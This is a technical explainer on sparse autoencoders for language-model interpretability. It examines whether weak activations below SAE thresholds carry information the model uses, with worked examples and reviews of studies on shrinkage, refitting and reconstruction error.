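# Do the weak activations that sparse autoencoders discard matter to the model?

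## What a sparse autoencoder discards and what it would mean for that to matter

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs because the raw state is hard to read. It is a long row of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An SAE represents the row as a combination of entries from a large learned dictionary, each with a strength, and researchers hope that each entry stands for one recognisable thing. For any one word, the SAE typically keeps a few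 dozen entries and sets the strengths of the rest to zero.

Some of the features left off the short list had weak positive activations before the SAE set them to zero. If those activations are noise, omitting them loses nothing. If the model uses them, a researcher who studies only the list has an incomplete account of the computation, and a claim to have decomposed the model completely is wrong to that extent.

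### Activation vectors, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds an activation vector for the token, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Most SAE research assumes that the model stores properties of the text as directions in the space of such vectors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the familiar example from word embeddings: subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", add the vector for "woman", and the result is the vector for "queen". Each such property is a feature, and an activation vector x is then approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

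x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant offset, each d is a direction of length one, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Most strengths are zero on most tokens, since most text has nothing to do with shovels or Korean.

A five-dimensional space has room for only five mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 features into five dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the networks stored the five most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, the networks stored more than five by using directions that were not quite perpendicular. This is called superposition, and it causes interference between readings. If the directions for "shovel" and "garden" have a dot product of 0.15, a token that contains "shovel" at strength 2.0 and no "garden"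 will still give a reading of 2.0 × 0.15 = 0.3 along the "garden" direction. A token in which "garden" is faintly present could give the same reading.

In the toy networks, a negative bias followed by a ReLU (a function that passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero) removed small amounts of interference. This is at least a precedent for a network that discards weak readings in its own computation, which counts in favour of SAEs that do the same. However, Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

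### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE tries to recover the strengths and the directions from activation vectors alone. Each entry of its dictionary is a latent. The encoder takes the dot product of x with a learned vector for each latent and adds a bias, which gives the latent's pre-activation. An activation rule then turns the pre-activations into strengths f, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by its latent's direction and sums the results, plus a bias, into a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts all of these parameters to reduce a loss of the form

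‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where the first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, S(f) penalises lists that are too long or too strong, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, went up to 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. With 131,072 latents and an L0 below 100, which is a common setting, more than 99.9% of the latents are zero on a typical token. The dispute is about the small minority of those zeros where the reading fell just short of the cut-off.

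As Bricken and colleagues point out, training does not take into account a direction's effects later in the model. The loss counts a component by its squared length, but the next layer may amplify that component or ignore it, so a component that is small in the SAE's loss can still have a large effect on the model. For example, if a later neuron weights one feature by 10 and another by 1, a strength of 0.3 in the first changes that neuron's input by 3, while a strength of 2.0 in the second changes it by only 2.

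### Soft and hard thresholds

The penalty's effect on a weak reading is easiest to see when the dictionary is orthonormal (its directions all have length one and are mutually perpendicular) and there are no biases. Each latent has a reading z, the dot product of x with its direction. By Pythagoras, the squared error is the sum of (z − f)² over all latents, plus a constant, so one can find the best f for each latent separately.

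Early SAEs used an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the latents' strengths to the loss. For one latent with reading z, the task is to find the strength f ≥ 0 that minimises (z − f)² + λf. Setting the derivative −2(z − f) + λ to zero gives f = z − λ/2. The penalty therefore lowers readings above λ/2 by that amount and sets the rest to zero, which is called soft thresholding.

An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for every active latent, whatever its strength. Keeping a latent at f = z adds λ and leaves no error, while dropping it adds an error of z² and no penalty. Minimizing the loss therefore amounts to hard thresholding, which keeps a latent at full strength if z² exceeds λ and sets it to zero otherwise.

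A cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1 under the L1 penalty and λ = 0.25 under the L0 penalty. At this cut-off, the two rules treat a weak and a strong reading as follows.

| Reading z | Soft threshold: f | Squared error | Hard threshold: f | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0 |

Both rules delete the weak latent's 0.3. The soft rule also reduces the strong latent from 2.0 to 1.5, which adds more error than deleting the weak one. This underestimation of latents that stay active is called shrinkage, and it is unrelated to weak features.

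Real dictionaries have far more latents than dimensions, so they cannot be orthonormal. Each latent's reading then includes interference from other latents, and the activations can no longer be worked out one latent at a time. A proper search would find them step by step, but the encoder has to estimate them in a single pass. The two rules still describe well what the main designs do.

### Four designs

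Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder combines a ReLU with an L1 penalty and behaves like the soft rule. The ReLU removes only negative numbers, so the encoder's bias determines which positive readings become zero. With a bias of −0.5, a reading of 0.3 becomes −0.2 before the ReLU and zero after it, while a reading of 2.0 becomes 1.5.

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduces an encoder with two paths. A gating path determines which latents are active, a second path estimates their strengths, and the L1 penalty applies only to the gating path. The reconstructions had the right overall magnitude, whereas those of the older design were systematically too small. Correcting an older SAE's strengths without changing its directions recovered only a small part of the improvement, so the L1 penalty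 had apparently also made the learned directions worse.

The TopK design, which Gao and colleagues adopted, has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the cut-off varies from token to token. The same pre-activation of 0.3 can be kept on one token and zeroed on another where at least k others are larger. Gao and colleagues list the clamping of small activations to zero as one of the design's benefits, because the examples that remain for each latent are more alike.

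JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), applies the hard rule with a separate learned threshold θ for each latent. A pre-activation above θ passes unchanged, and anything below becomes zero. With an L0 penalty in the loss, training raises θ when keeping pre-activations right at the threshold improves the reconstruction by less than λ on average, and lowers it when keeping them improves it by more. In the orthonormal case, θ settles where θ² = λ, as derived above. The gated design with shared weights computes the same function but is trained differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of circuits extracted from language models, still lists L1 penalties, TopK and JumpReLU as the available ways to make latents sparse.

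### The designers' case for a cut-off

In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a toy example to argue for thresholds. A latent's pre-activation is high when its feature is present, and low but sometimes positive when the feature is absent. A plain ReLU lets the low positive values through, so the list of active features includes absent ones. Lowering the bias enough to remove these false positives also lowers every true activation, which is shrinkage again. A threshold removes the false positives without changing the true activations. The example is plausible because interference from superposition produces low positive values like these.

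Gao and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They explained latents in GPT-2 small with short token patterns that could include wildcards, then measured the share of each latent's activations that its pattern matched. This share was more than 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false positives, which they take as a sign that TopK produces fewer spurious activations. The inference is reasonable but weak because, as they concede, token patterns capture only very simple regularities. A faint activation that depends on the meaning of a whole paragraph would also count as spurious.

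The toy picture also leaves out features that are present but weak. Where true and false readings overlap, any threshold discards both. False positives near θ push the learned threshold up because they make borderline readings less useful for reconstruction, but a larger λ also pushes it up, so the threshold doesn't mark the point at which a feature stops being present. Two SAEs trained on the same model with different values of λ can therefore classify the same reading differently, one as a feature and the other as noise.

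*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) directly examines pre-activations that fell below the cut-off. It compares prompts such as "This is a shovel" with versions that add an adjective, such as "yellow". Adding the adjective typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents, although one would expect them to stay on, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik et al. then inspected the pre-activations on the noun for those lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer. In Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, about 80% of these pre-activations were close to zero (for JumpReLU SAEs, within one threshold of it on either side), and few were strongly negative.

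This result covers only pre-activations below the cut-off, not the whole reconstruction error. It is consistent with "shovel" features remaining faintly present after falling below the cut-off. It is equally consistent with the features being gone and leaving only interference, although Bolik and colleagues doubt that interference alone explains losses this large. They changed the prompts but did not directly change the model's internal state, so the experiment does not test whether the model uses what remains.

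### Five sources of error

Subtracting the reconstruction from the original activation gives the SAE error, x − x̂. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call it dark matter and propose a model of what it contains. If w is the true strength of a feature, y its true direction, and ŵ and ŷ the SAE's versions of the two, then

SAE error = Σ (wy − ŵŷ) over learned features + Σ wy over absent features + a dense component

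The first sum, introduced error, covers all errors on features for which the SAE has a latent. It therefore combines several faults that we need to separate to judge whether weak activations matter. Separating them gives five sources of error in all, plus a smaller one, which is that the directions may be slightly off.

Sub-threshold activity occurs when a learned feature is really present but at a strength that the SAE sets to zero, as when w is 0.3 and ŵ is 0. A positive pre-activation is not enough to show that the feature is present, as the "garden" example showed. Each case adds little squared error, but there may be many of them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a model in which an activation has one stable component and a random remainder spread evenly over many perpendicular directions, all of them in the dictionary. If the remainder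 has a typical length of 3 and is spread over 100 directions, the typical reading in each is 0.3 in size, and about 95 of the 100 fall below a cut-off of 0.5. Yet the remainder as a whole has a squared length of about 9, compared with 4 for a single strong feature at 2.0.

Shrinkage affects latents that stay active, as when w is 2.0 and ŵ is 1.5. To measure it, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and refitted only the strengths. The strengths rose on average in ReLU SAEs but showed no bias either way in TopK SAEs. Engels and colleagues still find that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, are about 10% shorter than the original activations. This need not come from shrinkage, because a reconstruction that gets every active latent exactly right but omits perpendicular components worth 19% of the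 squared length will also be 10% shorter.

Features absent from the dictionary have no latent, so the autoencoder misses them however strongly they activate. A larger dictionary recovers some of them, but the activation rule also limits which concepts an autoencoder can capture. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each rule is built on an assumption about the geometry of concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU latents respond only on one side of a flat boundary, so they fail on a concept that no flat boundary separates from the others. TopK allots the same number of latents to every token, so it poorly reconstructs any concept that needs more dimensions than that.

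The dense component is the part of the activation that no short list of directions can express. It might be noise, or structure that SAEs cannot represent. The evidence for it is indirect. Gao and colleagues plotted reconstruction error against dictionary size and found that the curves fitted much better with a constant term, which adding latents would not remove. They suggest unstructured noise as one explanation. The word "dense" has a second use in this literature. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) applies it to latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Those latents belong to the dictionary and contribute to the reconstruction, so they are not part of the dense component.

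The last source of error is the encoder selecting the wrong latents. It can miss a strong feature when interference from other features pushes the pre-activation below the threshold. For example, w might be 2.0 while the reading is only 0.3. The encoder can also switch on a latent whose feature is absent, and the error then contains the negative of that latent's contribution. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a step-by-step search over the same decoder directions, with the same number of active latents. This reduced the share of variance that the reconstruction missed by 3 to 5%, so the ordinary encoder loses some accuracy, but not much.

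Standard practice groups everything the SAE discards together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, inserts the SAE's reconstruction into the running model along with the error vector, which it holds fixed, so that the outputs exactly match the original model's. It scores each latent for its part in the output but leaves the error as a single unlabelled term.

### Three meanings of "matters"

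The claim that the discarded part matters can mean three different things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The discarded part can matter in the sense that it has structure. A residue of real features should be regularly related to the activation it came from, while pure noise would not be. Engels and colleagues test for this by measuring how much of the error a linear map can predict from the activation (the linear error) and how much is left over (the nonlinear error). Finding structure rules out the simplest version of the noise hypothesis, but it does not show that the discarded part carries anything of interest, because a systematic fault in the SAE, such as shrinkage, also produces regular errors.

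The discarded part can also matter in the sense that information can be decoded from it. This is usually tested with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the text from a vector. Gao and colleagues used probes on 61 yes-or-no tasks to see whether their SAEs had latents for properties such as sentiment. According to their formula, the probes take pre-activations as input, which are the latents' values before the TopK rule sets any of them to zero. A good score therefore shows that a latent's direction carries information about the property, but not whether that information remains after TopK is applied.

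A deeper limitation of decoding is that a probe may recover information the model doesn't use. Bricken and colleagues raised a similar worry when they chose the SAE over more powerful methods of dictionary learning, which they thought might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot access. Suppose "garden" is faintly present whenever "shovel" is strongly present. A probe on the weak "garden" activation will succeed, even though the model may take everything it needs from "shovel".

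In the strongest sense, the discarded part matters if the model's output depends on it. Neither of the weaker findings establishes this. A later layer may filter out a faint feature even if it is clean and decodable, as the toy networks did with their negative biases. The output can also depend on something without structure, since adding enough random noise to an activation will change the output of almost any model. To test for dependence, a researcher has to remove or restore the discarded part inside the running model and measure how the output changes.

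Most published experiments run the model on the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation (splicing), or do the reverse. Splicing removes everything in the error at once. If the output gets worse, the model depended on something in the error, but that could as easily be a strong feature the SAE never learned as a weakly active feature it did learn. A test of sub-threshold activity has to change only the contributions of learned features below their cut-offs, which requires first distinguishing them from the rest of the error.

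## Separating sub-threshold activity from the rest of the error

Researchers can estimate how strongly the features that an SAE sets to zero were present in four ways. They can use the silent latents' raw pre-activations as the estimate, project the SAE error onto a silent latent's direction, refit the strengths with the decoder frozen, or train an SAE with a higher L0 and look at what else it keeps. All four can indicate a weak feature that is not there, and most of the reasons appear even in a dictionary of two latents.

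### Two overlapping directions

Suppose the two latents have directions d₁ and d₂ of length one, with a cosine of 0.5 between them. The encoder reads the dot product of the activation with each direction, and a hard threshold sets every reading below 0.8 to zero. The activation x = d₁ + 0.2d₂ contains one feature at full strength and a second one weakly. The readings are

x·d₁ = 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1

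x·d₂ = 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7

The threshold sets the second latent to zero, so the reconstruction is 1.1d₁ and the SAE error is −0.1d₁ + 0.2d₂. The error has length √0.03, or about 0.17. This is slightly less than the discarded 0.2 because the first latent's activation is 0.1 too high, which makes up for part of the loss. The error therefore differs from the discarded feature even when nothing else has gone wrong.

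### Adding back raw pre-activations

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold after training, so that the decoder adds the silent latent back at its raw reading. The reconstruction becomes 1.1d₁ + 0.7d₂, but the length of the error rises from 0.17 to 0.56 because only 0.2 of the 0.7 came from the weak feature. The other 0.5 was interference from d₁, which the reconstruction already contained.

If x = d₁, the weak feature is absent, but the silent latent's raw reading is still 0.5, entirely because of interference. The thresholded reconstruction is already perfect, so adding back the raw reading creates an error of length 0.5.

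Similarly, when a trained TopK SAE runs with a larger k than it had in training, the reconstruction improves a little for values just above the trained k, then gets much worse as k increases further. Latents just below the cut-off may therefore carry some signal, but including more raw activations soon adds more interference than signal.

Interference can also hide a feature completely. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, where the second and third point in opposite directions. The three features' true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The opposed features largely cancel, leaving readings of 0.2 and −0.2, and the ReLU sets the negative one to zero. An SAE with exactly the right directions and no L1 penalty therefore outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

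The SAE reconstructs the activation in this example perfectly. The activation contains only the difference between the two opposed features, so a feature at strength 0.8 has disappeared without leaving any SAE error. The next layer receives the same activation and cannot recover the feature either. The model lost this information before the SAE was applied, so the SAE did not discard it.

### Projecting the error onto a silent latent

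Taking the dot product of d₂ with the SAE error instead of the whole activation removes much of the interference, because the error excludes what the active latents reconstructed. For x = d₁, the error and the projection are both zero, which is correct because x contains no d₂. For x = d₁ + 0.2d₂, the projection is −0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.15, compared with the true coefficient of 0.2.

This is a quarter too low because the active latent has already absorbed the part of the weak feature that lies along d₁. If c is the cosine between the two directions, the projection in this example returns 1 − c² of the weak feature's true strength. The closer a silent latent's direction is to an active one's, the more the projection underestimates the silent latent's feature.

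Other kinds of error can also have a component along d₂. Suppose x = d₁ and an L1 penalty has lowered the active latent's strength from 1.0 to 0.8. The error is then 0.2d₁, and its projection onto d₂ is 0.1, even though the weak feature is absent.

Features that the SAE never learned cause a larger problem. Let d₃ be the direction of such a feature, perpendicular to d₁ but with a cosine of 0.5 to d₂. The activation d₁ + 0.4d₃ gives the silent latent a reading of 0.7, the same as if its own feature were present at 0.2. The error is 0.4d₃, and its projection onto d₂ is 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 obtained when the weak feature was present. Any cut-off on the size of the projection that is low enough to include the weak feature would therefore also include this case.

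### Refitting strengths with the decoder frozen

A refit takes the decoder's directions as given and looks for the strengths that bring their weighted sum closest to the activation. With both latents allowed, the best strengths a and b for x = d₁ + 0.2d₂ satisfy

a + 0.5b = 1.1

0.5a + b = 0.7

The solution is a = 1 and b = 0.2, which are the true strengths, so the error disappears. For x = d₁, the right-hand sides are 1.0 and 0.5, and the solution is a = 1 and b = 0. The refit recovers the true strengths because its equations include the overlap between the directions, whereas the encoder computes each latent's activation separately.

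This weakness applies to SAE encoders in general. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) prove that they cannot infer sparse strengths accurately even when a better method can. In their experiments, more sophisticated methods recovered the strengths much better with little extra computation.

Refitting can still assign strength to a latent whose feature is absent. For x = d₁ + 0.4d₃, it gives the second latent a strength of 0.27 and shortens the error from 0.40 to 0.33. A better reconstruction therefore does not prove that the restored latent's feature was present. The table compares the estimates for d₂ in all four cases.

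| Activation | True strength of d₂ | Raw reading | Projection of the error | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ + 0.2d₂ | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| d₁ | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| d₁, active latent shrunk to 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| d₁ + 0.4d₃, no latent for d₃ | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that real dictionaries have more latents than the activation has dimensions, so many different sets of strengths produce exactly the same activation. A refit allowed to use every latent can usually remove all the error, including noise, and its solution is not unique. Researchers therefore have to restrict the refit, and the restriction they choose determines whether it can detect weak latents at all.

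### Gradient pursuit at an unchanged L0

One restriction is to limit the number of latents. Gradient pursuit is a greedy search that starts with no latents. At each step it adds the latent whose direction best matches what remains unexplained, then adjusts the strengths of all latents chosen so far.

Using Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 near 60, Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search that kept L0 unchanged. This reduced the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part of the error barely changed. They suspect that the search mainly corrects "easy" linear errors such as shrinkage.

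These figures concern the whole SAE error and do not show how much allowing more latents would help. In the two-direction example, gradient pursuit limited to one latent picks d₁ at strength 1.1 and leaves the same error of 0.17 as the thresholded SAE. It can include the weak latent only by dropping the strong one. If allowed two latents, it would add d₂ on the second step and halve the error. An experiment that holds L0 fixed never adds such extra latents, so its result would be much the same whether or not the next hundred latents were useful.

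Raising the allowance would test this, but the test would need a control. Each extra direction gives the fit another coefficient to adjust, which tends to reduce the error even if the direction has nothing to do with the model. The silent latents would have to reduce the error by more than the same number of random directions, or of latents from an unrelated SAE.

The 3 to 5% may not be entirely due to better recognition of features either. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations whose true features are known, including SAEs whose encoder is matching pursuit, a simpler greedy search. Packing the features into fewer dimensions made them overlap more. As the overlap grew, the matching-pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but identified the true features less well, while the other designs explained less variance. The greedy search apparently used the overlap to improve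 its fit. The matching-pursuit SAEs also learned their directions with the search, whereas Engels and colleagues applied a search only after training, so the comparison is a reason for caution about their result but not direct evidence against it.

### Refining only the active latents

Another restriction is to refit only the strengths of the latents that the SAE made active, as in the shrinkage test described earlier. This cannot restore sub-threshold activity, because every silent latent stays at zero.

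Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran this test on a toy network that compresses 32 possible features into eight dimensions. Bal trained an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE on the network's activations, each with 128 latents and about four active at a time. Bal then refined the latents' strengths on 5,000 held-out activations.

| SAE | L0 | Squared error removed | Average change in active strengths |
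|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

As expected from shrinkage, the active L1 strengths were much too low, and raising them recovered most of the reconstruction gap. Refining the TopK strengths did not change their average but removed almost two thirds of the squared error, so some must have been too high and others too low.

In this network, most of the L1 SAE's error disappeared without any silent latent being switched on, so the size of that error is not a reliable measure of discarded activity. Nor is the remaining 8.8% an upper limit on the share due to discarded activity, because refined latents can compensate for what the silent ones left out. Suppose that the activation is again d₁ + 0.2d₂ and that an L1 SAE gives the active latent a strength of 0.9. The squared error is 0.07. Refining raises the strength to 1.1, above the true value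 of 1, and reduces the squared error to 0.03. Correcting the shrinkage alone, by raising the strength to 1, would have reduced it only to 0.04.

The small size of Bal's network exaggerates this effect. Adjusting the strengths of four latents in eight dimensions can remove about half the squared length of an error that points in a random direction, if none of the strengths has to become negative. Adjusting 60 latents in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B would remove less than 2%.

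Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, had already measured shrinkage in a real language model, Pythia-70m. The soft threshold determines both how much strong features shrink and which weak features are set to zero, so the two effects are easy to confuse. With their settings, the threshold is about 0.51 for a single isolated feature. Correcting the shrinkage of strong features does not restore the weak ones.

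To correct the shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder, gave each latent an adjustable scale and retrained the decoder without the L1 penalty. The same latents therefore stayed active on every token. Averaged over the six layers, the squared error fell by 9%. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction had raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, and the correction removed 24% of that increase. Adjusting only the scales and a constant offset reduced the squared error by 6% and removed 16% of the perplexity increase. These numbers are far below Bal's 91%, partly because Wright and Sharkey used one scale per latent for all tokens, whereas Bal refitted the strengths on each activation separately.

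The repaired reconstructions were still shorter than the original activations in five of the six layers. Wright and Sharkey tentatively attribute this to features missing from the encoder and other errors that the decoder cannot correct. Some of the remaining shortfall may be sub-threshold activity, but their experiment does not separate it from the other errors. When they also trained the encoder, many more latents became active, and they dropped those versions because the activations were no longer sparse. Without a sparsity penalty, training will activate any latent that reduces the error even slightly, whether or not its feature is present.

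They also point out that interference, as well as a penalty, can cause low strengths. If interference makes a latent's reading noisy, a linear fit will give that reading too small a coefficient, which statisticians call regression dilution. Retraining the decoder does not correct this effect because it arises in the encoder.

A better estimate of sub-threshold activity would compare two refits, one with only the active latents and one with the silent candidates added. In the two-direction example, the best fit with d₁ alone leaves a squared error of 0.03, and adding d₂ removes it. The first refit attributes everything the active latents can fit to them, so shrinkage does not inflate the estimate. The estimate would still include absent features that resemble a silent latent.

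### When the frozen directions are wrong

Every refit assumes that the decoder's directions match those of the model's features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations made from known features, with feature strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. They kept each trained SAE's decoder but replaced its encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that iteratively searches for the strengths that minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty. This did not meaningfully improve recovery of the true features, whether the search started from zero or from the SAE's own strengths.

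When they gave the same algorithm the true directions, it worked almost perfectly. A simple classifier could use the strengths the algorithm found to predict whether a chosen feature exceeded half strength with about 97% accuracy, even for combinations of features not seen in training. This held for up to 10,000 features. The learned directions were therefore the main obstacle. O'Neill and colleagues' proof is still valid, but a better encoder is of limited use when the dictionary is wrong. Engels and colleagues' small gain on Gemma is at least consistent with this.

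A refit on wrong directions can reduce the error while assigning strengths to combinations that the model does not use as units. FISTA is also a limited test of weak activations because its L1 penalty acts as a soft threshold, which replaces the SAE's cut-off with a new one.

### Comparing SAEs with different L0

Training a second SAE with a higher L0 avoids refitting, but it identifies what the sparser SAE discarded only if the two SAEs have learned the same latents. Otherwise, if an SAE with 200 active latents reconstructs the activation better than one with 50, the extra 150 can't be assumed to be what the sparser SAE discarded.

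Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that they generally have not. One of their toy models has 20 dimensions and five features, with two features present on average. The first feature tends to occur together with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first. This component was negative when the first feature instead tended to occur without the others.

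Minimizing squared error encourages this mixing. When an SAE has too few active latents to represent everything present, each one can reduce the error by also representing some of what usually accompanies its feature. In the two-direction example, if the weak feature were present at 0.2 whenever the strong one was at 1, a single latent pointing along d₁ + 0.2d₂ would reconstruct both perfectly. The error would be zero, but a researcher would probably label the latent with only the strong feature's name. The error of a low-L0 SAE can therefore understate how many weak features it fails to represent separately.

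Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 on a larger toy model with 50 features, of which 11 are present on average. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0. They also prove that when L0 is below the true number of features present, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected squared error, so training moves away from it.

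Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents, although many stayed correct, while setting it too low affected every latent. Comparing a sparser SAE with a higher-L0 one is therefore not a reliable way to find what the sparser one left out. Their reconstructions differ both because the higher-L0 SAE uses additional weak latents and because its dictionary is different, and the two SAEs may have no matching latents that could be used to separate these effects.

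The problem probably affects many SAEs in current use. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs with an L0 of around 200 did best on a set of more than 100 probing tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and so did those in the gradient pursuit experiment. The best L0 may differ between models, layers, and even latents. In an SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others.

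Training one SAE with a high L0 and raising its threshold afterwards is safer than changing L0 during training. The directions then stay the same, and the weak latents being tested are active at the lower threshold and silent at the higher one. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 during training from 20 to the correct 11, the SAE still learned the right features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Even with a single SAE, researchers would have to refit the strengths of the remaining latents at each threshold, because removing a latent changes the best strengths for those that overlap with it.

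## Testing whether the discarded part has structure

Engels and colleagues used linear regression to test whether the SAE error can be predicted from the activation. They measured the whole error, not just its sub-threshold part.

They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct the start more easily, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of these and scored it on the other 97,000 by R², the share of the target's variance that the regression predicts. The 329 SAEs came from Gemma Scope and from Llama Scope, a similar public collection for Llama.

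### Predicting the length of the error

The first regression predicts only how long the error is. It looks for a vector a and a constant c such that

a·x + c ≈ ‖x − x̂‖²

Engels and colleagues report an R² of 70 to 95%, although their layer-by-layer results are lower in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the activation's length or the model's own loss, did much worse. In the first few layers, however, the token's identity did better than the activation.

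They attribute the high scores to features that the SAE never learned. Suppose the error consists of two features with perpendicular unit directions d₁ and d₂, and that the first always has strength 3 when present and the second strength 4. The dot product of the error with a = 3d₁ + 4d₂ is then 9 when only the first is present, 16 when only the second is, and 25 when both are, which matches the error's squared length in each case. The fit gets worse when the strengths vary. If they follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the correlation is 0.90 (the paper prints 0.73, apparently because of an arithmetic mistake).

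A predictable length is weak evidence of structure, though. If the error were random noise that got larger whenever the text was computer code, its length would be predictable even though its direction was random.

### Predicting the error vector

The second regression is more demanding because it predicts the error itself. It looks for a matrix B and a constant vector c such that

Bx + c ≈ x − x̂

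The prediction Bx + c is called the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. The linear prediction explained 15 to 72% of the variance in the error (R²), and less for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. Engels and colleagues summarise this as about half of the error vector being linearly predictable. Noise unrelated to x would be far less predictable, so the simplest version of the noise hypothesis is wrong for the error as a whole.

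The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the percentages are averages over the dimensions of the activation, not shares of the error's total variance. If one dimension had a variance of 99 and an R² of 0.9, and another had a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.1, the average R² would be 0.5, but the map would predict 89% of the total variance.

Shrinkage could also produce a predictable error. If every reconstruction were 10% too short, the error would be a tenth of x, and a linear map would predict it perfectly. The predictable part of the error would then point in the same direction as x, with a cosine near 1. Engels and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.5, so uniform shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation.

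Uneven shrinkage could still give this result. If four perpendicular latents are equally strong and the SAE underestimates only one of them, the cosine between the error and x is exactly 0.5. But separate evidence suggests that shrinkage is small in these SAEs. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) found the single factor that would best rescale each SAE's reconstructions, and it was close to 1 for Gemma Scope.

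### A floor under the error

Linear regression splits the variance of the error into two parts that add up. Dividing both by the variance of the activations gives

FVU = linear share + nonlinear FVU

where the nonlinear FVU is the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstruction and the linear error together fail to explain.

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as SAEs got wider at a fixed L0. Wider SAEs had smaller errors only because their linear error was smaller. If the trend continues, adding latents will never bring the total FVU below the nonlinear part. In other layers, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, but there were fewer SAEs to compare.

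For the Gemma 2 9B SAEs with an L0 near 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the total as

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317)

This gives 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for about a million. The limit of 0.186 is higher than the nonlinear FVU, which implies that some linear error would remain even in a very large dictionary. The limit is an extrapolation from existing SAEs and, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes, it does not prove that any error is irreducible.

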